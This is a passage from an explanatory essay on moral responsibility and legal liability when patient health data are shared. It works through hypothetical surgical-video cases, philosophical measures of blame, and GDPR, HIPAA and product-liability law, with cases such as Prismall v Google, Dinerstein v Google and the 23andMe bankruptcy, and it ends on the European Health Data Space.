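The totals vary because the scores are not shares of a fixed amount. Two parties can each be fully responsible, so raising the hospital's responsibility need not lower the company's. Dividing a bill requires a different rule, such as the Shapley value, which would assign each of the three organisations a third of the bill whether one file or two were enough. Chockler and Halpern mention work on a version of their measure that uses the Shapley value.

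They also suggest giving some acts more weight. A party's score is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the changes needed. Suppose the hospital's file is so detailed that it gets a weight of 4, while the others get 1 each. When all three organisations release files and two are enough, the hospital scores 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the others each still score 1/2. This fits the intuition that a more revealing release carries more responsibility, but someone has to choose the weights.

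The last row of the table shows a serious problem. If 100 organisations release files about the patient, each scores about 1 per cent, so a company could lower its score by joining an industry in which everyone is careless. This is a numerical version of the problem of many hands. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often reject this kind of reduction, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

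Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, avoids the problem by holding everyone who contributed to such an outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. All 100 organisations would then have a reason to be careful. But the patient who posted about her operation also contributed to her exposure, so she too would be fully responsible unless she qualified for one of the exceptions Floridi allows.

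#### Adding what each party believed

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. A party's degree of blame is its expected responsibility, worked out from what it believed before it acted. Suppose the hospital is about to release its file and is sure that at least one of the other two organisations will release one, with even odds between one and both. If one does, the hospital will score 1, and if both do, it will score 1/2. Its degree of blame is:

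½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

If the hospital had thought there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody else would release anything, a 5 per cent chance that one of the two others would, and a 5 per cent chance that both would, its blame would be only 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × ½ = 0.075. If the hospital had been certain that nobody else would release anything, its blame would be 0.

Calculating blame from a party's own beliefs seems to reward wishful thinking. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow the calculation to use what the party should have believed. In their example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that proves fatal, without knowing about this side effect. The blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs, but high if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, if the registry had already announced its release on its website,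 the hospital cannot use its failure to check as an excuse.

The measure also separates blame from luck. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. They know that one of them has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but not which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, if ten companies publish unchecked files and only one patient is harmed, the nine companies whose files caused no harm were as careless as the tenth.

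In the published video case, the patient's post, the hospital's file, the company's advertisement and the colleague's search were all necessary. All four parties therefore score 1 for responsibility, and the patient differs from the others only in blame. She did not think a match was possible, so her blame is 0. If the company thought there was a one in ten chance that someone would recognise her, its blame is 0.1.

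That still seems too low for a company that could have removed the danger by deleting a date. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the other actions a party could have taken out of their definitions, but they accept that a moral judgement needs both. A one in ten chance of exposing a patient might be tolerable in a study that could save lives if there were no safer way to do it, but it is very hard to defend in an advertisement.

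### When nobody is at fault

Responsibility can also mean having a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who wrote software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The program worked as requested, but the programmer never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height and crushed a patient. Donald Gotterbarn, who discusses the case, wants computing professionals to see responsibility as an obligation to consider how their work could hurt people, rather than as something that arises only when others look for someone to blame. On this view, an engineer who exports surgical videos would have to consider who might see them and what else those people might know.

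Even careful people cannot foresee every way a patient might be identified. Suppose the company had removed the date, an independent expert had checked the file, and the patient had agreed to publication. Six years later, someone could still invent software that recognises people by their internal anatomy and match her video to a scan leaked by another hospital. The company and her own hospital would have done nothing wrong, but her video would still be online, along with those of 199 other patients.

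David Miller's *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) is about who should put a bad situation right. A person or organisation can have a special obligation to do so because of some connection with the people in trouble. The philosopher Collins (2016), in *Distributing states duties*, lists six such connections:

- causing the situation, even by accident
- bringing it about through one's own choices, whether or not one is to blame
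- being to blame for it
- being especially able to remedy it
- benefiting from it
- belonging to the same community as the people affected

In the case of the anatomy software, the company and the patient's own hospital both have several of these connections, and neither is to blame. The company chose to publish the videos, profited from them and can take them down today. The hospital supplied the videos, has treated the patients and may be the only party that can contact them. It would be sensible for the company to remove the videos and try to trace copies, and for the hospital to warn the patients. The leaked scan came from another hospital, which should tell its patients.

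Ability to help is hard to assess because it involves both how effective the help would be and how much the helper would have to give up. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post on Miller's argument, begins with the thought that the strongest swimmer on a beach has the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. Miller objects that this combines the two considerations. A national cybersecurity agency might be best at tracing copies of the videos, but only by taking staff away from responding to attacks on hospitals. The company may be slower but still be the right party to trace them.

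Miller gives no formula for ranking the connections when they point to different parties. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that states that caused a disaster and were to blame for it might escape the duty to remedy it. A careless company could likewise escape that duty if the hospital was better placed to help. But Miller's first concern is the people who need help, and in a passage that Brooks quotes, he calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. The two concerns are compatible if the hospital warns the patients at once and the careless company pays the hospital back. This works only if someone can make the company pay, and Brooks points out that no international body makes states pay.

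Miller's approach deals with one bad situation at a time, while Iris Marion Young was more interested in why such situations keep occurring. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) argues that people who contribute to social processes with unjust results share a responsibility to change those processes, even if each of them follows the accepted rules. Her main example is the clothing trade, in which shoppers, brands and factory owners all help sustain sweatshops.

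Medical data may sometimes fit this description. Underfunded hospitals look for income, companies compete to collect the most recordings, journals ask researchers to publish their data, and patients cannot easily get treatment without leaving a record. Each party may be acting reasonably while the risk to patients grows. It is debatable whether the result is unjust in Young's sense, because the same processes also produce better treatments. But patients have little power over how others weigh those benefits against the risks.

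Young suggests that people can decide what to do by considering their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others. A company with recordings from 300 hospitals has the power to set a stricter standard for the whole industry. Well-funded researchers who benefit from easy access to data can tolerate some inconvenience. Doctors' associations are already organised, so they can press for change more easily than a lone surgeon.

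A careless company might exploit a weakness in this approach. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down American voters' culpability for continuing the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. The company that left a date on a video could similarly blame the exposure on the whole data economy. But Young meant her model to supplement ordinary blame, not replace it, so the company can be guilty of a mistake and also share a duty to improve the industry.

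### Can a party be to blame for a risk it did not know about?

A company may control a file without realising that it is dangerous. If blame requires knowledge, the company's control over the file does not show that it is to blame in such cases, however much power it has.

*Ignorance and Blame*, by the philosopher Daniel Miller (2019), gives two examples that help to show when ignorance is an excuse. Someone who puts arsenic in a friend's tea is blameless if another person has secretly swapped it for the sugar. But someone who keeps sugar and arsenic in unlabelled jars on the same shelf deserves blame for mixing them up. A company that fails to notice a date because it never checks its files is like the person with the unlabelled jars. The careful company in the anatomy software case is more like the person deceived by the swap.

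Philosophers disagree about why the person with the unlabelled jars is to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether people must be aware that they are acting wrongly to be blameworthy, or whether it is enough that they could have been aware. On the stricter view, blame for ignorance must trace back to an earlier decision that someone made knowingly. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to react in time but chose to drink. Similarly, the company would be to blame if a manager had cancelled the checks to save money, knowing the risk, but not if nobody there had ever thought about dates.

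The stricter view, that people are to blame only for risks they were aware of, may be right for a tired nurse who forgets something. It is less convincing for an organisation that makes money from data, because it can pay people to think about risks. It would also give companies a reason not to investigate, since every risk they discovered could add to their blame.

What a company should know also changes over time. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Batya Friedman, a programmer released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than expected. Few people had any experience of worms then, so it was doubtful whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse now. Likewise, an official who released hospital records with full dates of birth in the early 1990s had a much better excuse than one who did so after Latanya Sweeney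 used such records to identify a governor.

The objection therefore succeeds when reasonable checks would have found nothing. In other cases, a party's control over the data gives it a duty to check, and it deserves blame for neglecting that duty. A company that is not to blame may still have to take files down, and it should answer the patient's questions about what happened. *Find the Gap* similarly proposes that the people behind AI systems should become more answerable to those the systems affect.

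### Does this treat patients as incapable?

If hospitals and companies carry most of the responsibility, patients can seem unable to look after themselves. Some of the Swiss registry experts described earlier thought that patients could not understand such matters. A hospital that accepts full responsibility for its data might also conclude that it should make every decision about them.

A hospital can be responsible for protecting patients' data without having the right to decide who receives it. For example, it can be responsible for removing dates from files while each patient decides whether a company gets her file at all. Similarly, a mechanic is responsible for repairing a car's brakes properly, but the owner still decides where to drive.

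Excusing the patient for her post does not imply that she was unintelligent, because she lacked information that the hospital and the company had. A professor of computer science who had her gallbladder removed that day would have lacked it too. If the two organisations had told the patient about the video, she could have changed her post or objected to the publication. Many of their duties would give her more control over what happens to her.

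Patients who have more control also take on some responsibility. Suppose the hospital had clearly told the patient that the company would publish the video with the date on it, and that anyone who knew when she had her operation could identify her. If she agreed and then posted the date of her operation, it would be condescending to claim that she had no part in what followed. But the hospital and the company would still share responsibility, because they could have removed the date from the video.

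Young goes further and thinks that victims of an unjust system share the responsibility to change it, since they have the strongest interest in change and often understand the problem best. This view treats patients as capable, but it could demand a lot of someone who is ill. A patients' association with paid staff can reasonably campaign for safer data sharing, but a woman recovering from surgery whose employer has just learned about her hepatitis may have to leave that work to others for a while.

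Patients could also be given responsibility without much real control. A company could offer a patient a page with 40 privacy settings and blame her for leaving one of them on. She would formally have had a choice, but under Zwitter's conditions she is responsible only if she also knew, or should have known, what the setting did. The company wrote the page and chose the defaults, so it should have to show that an ordinary patient could have understood the choice.

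## Who is legally liable when patients are wronged?

The gallbladder patient whose hepatitis C became known at work has a good moral complaint against the company that published her operation. Winning compensation is harder, because she generally has to prove that the company owed her a legal duty and broke it, that she suffered a kind of harm courts recognise, and that the breach caused the harm.

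Any of these steps can fail when several parties have handled the data. The patient has dealt only with the hospital, so she has no contract with the company, and the agreement between the two organisations may give her no rights. To prove a breach, she has to find out who left the date in the file and what the agreement allowed, but other people hold the evidence. If nobody had recognised her and she had only lost sleep worrying that someone might, a court could decide that she had suffered no harm it could compensate. To dispute causation, the hospital can point to the company's website, the company can point to the hospital's file, and both can point to her own post and her colleague.

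### Claims under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these steps easier. It applies throughout the European Union, and Britain kept its own version after leaving. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation from a controller or processor for damage that an infringement causes, so a patient can claim without having a contract with either.

The hospital is a controller, and so is the company if the video it published still counted as personal data. Organisations that decide together why and how to process data are joint controllers. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a German training company was a joint controller with Facebook for data about visitors to the company's Facebook page, although the company saw only anonymous statistics. A hospital that planned a study with a software company could therefore be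 a joint controller even if only the company opened the files. A processor, such as a firm that only stores the videos, is liable only if it breaks one of the GDPR's duties for processors or disobeys the controller's lawful instructions.

If the hospital and the company are both responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the patient for all of it. If a court awards her €6,000, she can collect the full amount from the hospital, which can then recover the company's share. She does not have to establish how responsibility is divided between them before she is paid. Once she has shown that an infringement harmed her, a controller can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

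This works less well when the harm comes from several separate releases. If a hospital, a company and a disease registry each publish a file that is harmless on its own, each can argue that its processing broke no rule and that it had no part in what the others did.

### When coded data count as personal

A company may also argue that the GDPR does not apply because it never knew whose data it had. The leading ruling on this comes from a banking case. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The Board sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them the comments would go to Deloitte.

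The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this approach "relative" because the same file can be personal data for one party and not for another. The Single Resolution Board still had to tell people about the transfer, because its duty to inform them arose when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were. The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

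A hospital therefore cannot keep quiet about sharing coded videos just because the company will be unable to identify the patients. The company may have no duties under the GDPR while it keeps those videos on its own computers, but publishing them changes this. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the same court held that data can be personal, even for the party supplying them, if that party makes them available to someone with reasonable means of identifying the person. The gallbladder patient's colleague needed only a public post to identify her, so the company would struggle to argue that her video was anonymous.

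### Distress without financial loss

Even if the patient keeps her job and loses no money, she may have a claim, because Article 82 of the GDPR also covers "non-material" damage. European courts have spent several years deciding what that includes.

An employee of a German bank, Quirin Privatbank, mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant to someone outside the recruitment process. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the recipient then contacted the applicant. The applicant feared that the information would reach other employers and felt humiliated that someone knew his salary negotiations had failed. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such feelings can count as damage. heise online's *Job application data breach* emphasises that claimants must prove they had these feelings.

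A fear of misuse also has to be well founded to justify compensation. According to Bristows' *GDPR more CJEU decisions on compensation for non material damage*, the Court has ruled that "a mere allegation of fear, with no proven negative consequences" is not enough. The gallbladder patient could describe what her colleague did, but a patient whose coded file is on a stranger's server would have more trouble showing that her fear was well founded, even if she worried just as much.

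Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires less. In November 2025, after criminals put a music streaming service's customer data on the darknet, the court reaffirmed that losing control of personal data is itself non-material damage, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). But the German judges also accept that an infringement alone gives no right to damages, as Arpali notes in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* (2026). For example, a hospital that fails to keep a proper register of its data processing breaks the GDPR, but no patient loses control of their data as a result.

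In *Farley v Paymaster*, the Court of Appeal in England ruled in August 2025 that data protection claims do not have to reach any threshold of seriousness, but that any fear of misuse must be well founded. The case concerned police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses.

Compensation is usually small. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that in January 2025 an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to the United States, and that the decision was then appealed. In an earlier case about data scraped from Facebook, a German court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for a simple loss of control over data. Few people would hire a lawyer for that amount, but if 1.6 million patients each had a €100 claim, the total would be €160 million, so it matters a great deal whether they can sue together.

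The gallbladder patient may want to prevent future misuse of her video more than she wants money. She can ask the company to erase it, but the GDPR may not entitle her to a court order forbidding misuse. In the Quirin case, the Court found that the GDPR gives no right to such an order to someone who has not asked for erasure, though national law may. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025) discusses how such orders interact with compensation. A claimant who obtains an order keeps the right to full compensation, because the order does not remedy distress already suffered.

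### *Prismall v Google and DeepMind*

In October 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust sent identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to Google and its AI company DeepMind. A live feed continued until September 2017. The companies were developing Streams, an app to help doctors detect acute kidney injury, but their contract also let them use the data for wider purposes. None of the patients knew about the transfer at the time, and the trust had not used the legal procedure for sharing confidential records without consent.

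In July 2017 the data protection regulator, the ICO, told the trust that processing the records to test the app had not fully complied with the law. DeepMind publicly admitted that it had made mistakes. The trust gave the regulator an undertaking about its future use of data. A law firm that the trust commissioned concluded that the trust had not breached confidentiality, because testing could count as part of direct care, but the National Data Guardian disagreed.

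Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free Hospital, sued on behalf of all the patients. He first brought a data protection claim, but dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim for millions of iPhone users in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Under the data protection act in force at the time, those users could not get compensation just for losing control of their data. Prismall's new claim was for misuse of private information, which requires a "reasonable expectation of privacy" and a minimum level of seriousness.

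English law lets one person sue on behalf of many others only if they all have "the same interest". Both sides agreed that every one of the 1.6 million patients therefore needed a realistic chance of winning. Since the claim could not rely on anyone's individual circumstances, the judges had to imagine the patient with the weakest case. This patient went to hospital once, for something neither sensitive nor embarrassing, and was not distressed by the transfer. The record might barely mention the condition, and the patient might have posted about it publicly on social media, for example about a suspected broken leg that turned out to be bruised.

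In 2023, a High Court judge dismissed the whole claim in *Prismall v Google*, a representative action on behalf of patients, because a patient relying only on facts shared by the whole group would probably lose. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. A patient with HIV or a history of abortion could have had a much stronger case, but the lawyers had to leave out those facts because they didn't apply to everyone in the group.

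The Court of Appeal did not endorse what Google had done. Google's lawyers had challenged the patients' claim to privacy by citing press interviews with two of them, including Prismall, who had described his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The court called this argument "not an attractive one", because Google had taken large amounts of patients' data for its own commercial purposes without their knowledge. It also said that patients who publicise part of their treatment do not necessarily lose their privacy in the rest of the record.

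Individual patients could still sue if they were within the time limit, but most are probably too late. The usual limit for such claims in England is six years, and the feed had stopped more than seven years before the appeal judgment. There are exceptions, for example when a defendant has deliberately concealed the facts.

The same-interest rule protects people from a representative who might sacrifice their case to help others. In Prismall's case, it left the patients with strong claims without a joint claim. The judges in *Lloyd* had described another route, in which a court first decides the questions that everyone shares and then assesses each person's harm separately. Prismall's lawyers did not propose it. It might have worked better, but someone would have had to pay to examine thousands of individual claims, each worth little.

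### American patients and HIPAA

The main American health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers health insurers, clearing houses that process their claims, most healthcare providers, and contractors that handle patients' data for any of them. It does not cover a company that receives properly de-identified records for its own research, or most fitness apps and companies that sell genetic tests directly to the public.

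Congress gave patients no right to sue under HIPAA and left enforcement to the federal health department and state attorneys general. A patient can complain to the department, which may investigate and impose a penalty, but the patient normally receives none of the money.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates some of the companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, mainly by acting against unfair or deceptive conduct. In 2023 the prescription discount company GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others without telling the users. The counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which went to customers.

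State law sometimes lets patients sue. Connecticut's highest court ruled in 2018 that a patient could sue a clinic for wrongly disclosing her records. People can also sue under Washington's My Health My Data Act, which covers many companies that HIPAA does not. In California, patients can recover $1,000 each when a provider negligently releases their information, without having to prove actual damage.

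Even California's rule does not guarantee compensation when records are stolen. In 2011 a thief took a computer holding the records of more than four million patients from the healthcare group Sutter Health. At $1,000 per patient, the group could have owed over $4 billion. A state appeal court dismissed the claim in 2014 because the patients could not allege that anyone had actually looked at the records. The ruling spared the group from possible ruin over one burglary, but it required patients to know what an unidentified thief had done with the computer.

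### *Dinerstein v. Google*

Matt Dinerstein stayed twice at the University of Chicago's hospital in June 2015. The university later gave Google the records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016, so they could develop software to predict patients' future medical events. The university removed names but left in treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes.

Dinerstein had Google's apps on his smartphone. He argued that Google could identify his records by comparing their dates with the times his phone was at the hospital. He did not allege that Google had done so.

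In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the patient relied mainly on paperwork from the university's hospital because HIPAA gave him no right to sue. The hospital had promised to follow federal law and to get written permission before selling his medical information. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found it plausible that the university had broken both promises. The university had received a permanent licence to use Google's trained models for its own non-commercial research, which seemed to count as payment because a sale under HIPAA's rules does not require cash. Pallmeyer also rejected the argument that patients could not use a contract to enforce a standard taken from HIPAA.

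Dinerstein still lost, because he could not show a financial loss that Illinois law recognised. He said he had paid for privacy he did not get, but he could not say how much of his bill covered it. He asked for a royalty on the use of his records, but royalties normally depend on a property right, and the judge found none. John Moore's claim to own his cells had failed in a similar way. The hospital's form also ruled out compensation for patients if the research proved valuable. Illinois courts seldom award damages for distress over a broken contract.

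The appeal court went further in July 2023, holding that Dinerstein had no standing because he had not suffered the concrete injury that federal courts require before they will consider a claim. The judges said he was challenging "an event that caused him no harm". According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a breach of contract was not enough on its own, and neither was a risk of future identification, especially when Google had taken no steps to identify him.

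Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) concludes that a data holder is liable only if there is "some bad intent or actual bad act". This reading seems too broad, because the plaintiff, Dinerstein, lost for lack of a concrete injury. A patient who lost her job because of a careless release of her data would have had such an injury, even if nobody meant any harm.

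Courts are reasonably wary of claims based on possible harm, since almost any shared file could one day harm somebody. But under the ruling, patients must show something they can rarely discover. If a company secretly identified patients, only the company could prove it, and the patients could not make it hand over its files without a lawsuit. A regulator could investigate without any injured patient, so the choice of regulator and its budget are very important in the American system.

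### 23andMe and promises in a bankruptcy

23andMe sold genetic tests to about 15 million people. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its customers' data were among its most valuable remaining assets, and HIPAA did not apply to them. The company's privacy statement had promised customers control over their data, but it also warned that the data could be sold in a bankruptcy and said that the statement would continue to apply after a sale.

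When 23andMe went bankrupt, the FTC's chairman wrote that any buyer should honour the company's privacy promises. The bankruptcy court appointed an independent privacy ombudsman, Neil Richards, who had earlier proposed with Woodrow Hartzog that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. More than two dozen states argued in court that 23andMe could not sell genetic data without each customer's express consent.

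The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million. A non-profit institute led by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and the court approved that sale in June 2025. The institute agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data. By then about 1.9 million people had asked to have their data deleted.

The promises still applied on paper after the sale, helped by publicity, pressure from the states and a buyer who agreed to keep them. A less willing buyer might have accepted the old policy and later rewritten it, as companies commonly reserve the right to do. Customers could delete their own files, but not a cousin's, which contains some of the same genes. They also had no say in who bought the company, although many had presumably chosen it partly for its policies. Legislation could bind each new owner of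 the data to the same privacy duties, as Balkin proposes. Without it, customers have to hope that the next owner's promises are as good and that a court will enforce them.

The bankruptcy also affected victims of an earlier data breach. In 2023, hackers used passwords stolen from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts, then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to reach information about 6.9 million people. The company's lawyers blamed customers for reusing passwords. That could explain how hackers entered the 14,000 accounts, but nearly all of the people affected were exposed through somebody else's account. In June 2025, the ICO fined the company £2.31 million for failing to protect British users. American victims had to seek compensation from a bankrupt company, in a settlement worth up to $50 million, or less than $8 each if shared equally.

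### Faulty software and lost data

Under product liability, by contrast, the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, when few products contained software. It has been in force since December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the starting point by a day. The new rules now cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

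According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), the new rules cover software, including AI systems, whether it is built into a machine, sold separately or supplied as an online service. Free and open-source software is excluded unless someone supplies it commercially.

Suppose software that guides surgeons highlights the wrong duct, and a surgeon following it cuts the patient's bile duct. The patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer if she proves that the software was defective and caused her injury. Because the company has all the documents, a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The manufacturer is still responsible if the fault came from an update under its control. People normally have ten years from when a product goes on sale to claim, but the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*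 notes that this extends to 25 years in exceptional cases where symptoms appear slowly.

The directive protects people's data much less than their bodies. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists the damage covered as death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The law firm Morais Leitão gives the deletion of files from a hard disk as an example of data destruction. A patient whose diabetes app wipes three years of her glucose readings could therefore claim for the loss. If the hospital's software wipes the same readings from her medical record, she probably could not claim for the lost data, because the hospital uses it professionally, but she could claim if the missing readings led to treatment that injured her.

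A leak usually falls outside the directive because copying a file does not destroy it. The information in a dataset is also not a product, so a hospital that supplies inaccurate records does not count as their manufacturer. A patient might have a claim under the directive if insecure software exposed her diagnosis and she developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. Ordinary embarrassment or worry would not be enough, though Article 82 of the GDPR might cover it.

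### Where law and morality part

A manufacturer that tested its software thoroughly can still be liable for a defect that its tests missed. This fits the moral idea that those who expose others to risk for their own purposes should help repair the harm, even if they are not to blame. However, the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

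The GDPR is slightly less strict. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a German medical service that had assessed one of its own employees, that Article 82 requires fault but presumes it. A hospital does not have to pay if it can prove it was careful, but a careful hospital with poor records may be unable to prove this and have to pay. If a hospital and a company are both liable and the company goes bankrupt, the hospital may also have to pay the company's share of the damages.

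Once a controller is liable, the damages it owes do not depend on how badly it behaved. Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages* explains that damages compensate for harm, while regulators do consider fault when they set fines. A company that deliberately sold a patient's diagnosis and one that emailed it to the wrong address would owe her the same damages if the harm were the same. European law thus separates liability from culpability more clearly than Neumuth did. This arrangement is sensible as long as regulators impose fines, but in the Royal Free case the ICO settled for an undertaking instead.

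Blameworthy parties often escape liability for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. If ten companies are equally careless with patients' videos but only one patient is recognised, nine of the companies will probably owe no compensation. People whom an insurer penalises because of a study of their community may be unable to claim that anyone breached their own data. Pallmeyer read the documents as plausibly showing that the University of Chicago broke its promise to its patients, but no court ever decided whether it had.

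This gap is partly defensible, because if every broken promise led to damages, a hospital could lose money meant for treatment over a mistake that hurt no one. But a hospital can easily misread a dismissed claim as approval of its data deals. The judges in *Prismall* said expressly that their ruling did not decide whether individual patients had valid claims.

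## Which arrangements give patients more power, and do they work?

A lawsuit can help a patient only after something has gone wrong, and often it doesn't help even then. Other arrangements could give patients some power over their data beforehand, by letting them learn who uses it, withdraw, take part in decisions or share in the benefits. The table shows what each arrangement offers in principle.

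| Arrangement | Knowledge | Ability to leave | Say in decisions | Share of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | Public lists of projects and results | Opt-out, with exceptions | Officials consult patient groups | Published results |
| Secure analysis environment | Little | Easier to enforce | None | None |
| Public register of uses | Who uses which data, and why | Only alongside an opt-out | None | None |
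| Patient seats on access committees | For members | None | For members | Indirect |
| Data trust | Depends on the trust | Yes | Patients or trustees set conditions | Depends on the trust |
| Patient-owned cooperative | For members | Yes | Members vote | Members decide |

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is by far the largest of these arrangements. Its regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out what the surgical software company would have to do to get gallbladder videos from hospitals in several EU countries.

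The company applies to a health data access body, a public office that each member state must create or designate. The company explains its purpose, the expected benefit, its safeguards and who would have access to the data. Companies can qualify because the permitted purposes include developing products and training AI for the benefit of patients or health professionals. The access body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more.

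Once the company has a permit, the hospitals must supply the videos, normally within three months. This duty covers most organisations that hold health data, including companies. The data range from patient records to genetic results and readings from medical devices and wellness apps. Individual researchers and very small firms are exempt unless a member state decides otherwise. Organisations cannot withhold data just because they contain a trade secret, but the access body must refuse the application if it cannot protect the secret adequately. The company gets only anonymous data if they are enough for the project. Otherwise it gets coded data without the key.

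The company may not use the data for advertising, for decisions about anyone's job, insurance or credit, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. It also may not use the data to make other decisions that harm a person or group, or try to re-identify anyone. An insurer therefore could not get a permit to study a community and then raise its premiums. It is less clear whether the ban would stop an insurer that had only read someone else's published study. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe €40 million.

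If the company discovers something important about a patient's health, it must tell the access body, which tells the hospital. The hospital informs the patient or her doctor under the conditions set by national law, unless she has asked not to be told.

#### Opting out

A patient can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change her mind later. But opting out does not affect existing permits. If she opts out the day after the company receives a ten-year permit, the company can use her video for all ten years, and perhaps longer if the access body grants an extension. Member states may also let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out, for purposes such as public health and important research, if those bodies cannot get the data another way in time. A hospital that no longer needs to know whose file it holds does not have to identify the patient to honour an opt-out.

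Each member state designs its own opt-out. *Data altruism and the “consent” question* criticises this because the regulation is supposed to make the rules more uniform. Patients might be able to opt out with a single click in one country but have to find and post a form in another.

The European Commission's original proposal had no opt-out, partly because the Commission worried about the cost of relying on consent. Lawmakers added one after fierce criticism. For *The European Health Data Space*, Cervera de la Cruz, Lalova-Spinks and Shabani (2026) interviewed 27 experts from 23 European countries in 2024. Many saw the opt-out as an important right, but some feared that too many people would use it. "You want people not even to think about opting out", one said. Another thought the opt-out should be accessible but "not too much in your face either". These are the views of a few individuals,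 but they show a conflict of interest, because the people who depend on a complete database may also decide how clearly to tell patients that they can leave it.

*Health data sovereignty* (Timmermann, Atenas and colleagues, 2026) relays the criticism that the opt-out creates an illusion of control, because one person's refusal has little effect and there are many exceptions. This criticism seems too harsh if a patient only wants to keep her own record out of future projects, but it is fairer if she wants to influence who gets a permit. The regulation requires access bodies to cooperate with patients' representatives, but does not give those representatives a vote.

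#### Start dates and critics

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation applies in general, and member states must have named their access bodies |
| 26 March 2029 | Most rules on secondary use, including the opt-out; patients' rights over electronic summaries and prescriptions |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts; patients' rights over electronic scans, test results and discharge reports |
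| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network for secondary use |

Secondary use under these rules has not begun, so no one can yet count refused applications or measure effects on trust. Some technical details are also unsettled. *EU-Kommission*, on forschungsdaten.info, contains a call for comments on draft requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national systems.

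Critics' fears are therefore predictions. The 16 experts interviewed for *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* raised concerns about profit as well as confidentiality. One feared that people would "pay twice", first with their data and then for expensive medicines. The regulation does little to prevent this. Access fees may reflect only the cost of providing the data, so hospitals get no share of a company's profits. Companies must publish their results within 18 months, but do not have to sell the resulting products cheaply. This is less surprising given that, as *Secondary Use of Health Data in Canada and the European Union* finds, hopes of a single European market for health data strongly shaped the project.

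### Secure environments and public registers

Under the regulation, the company's engineers would have to analyse the videos on secure computer systems that the access body provides or oversees. Only people named in the permit could log in. The systems would record what the engineers did, and staff would check that any file the engineers wanted to download contained no personal data. A company under these rules could not lawfully have put the gallbladder patient's video on its website. But the rules apply to data obtained through a permit, so patients may not have this protection if their hospital shares files under a private contract.

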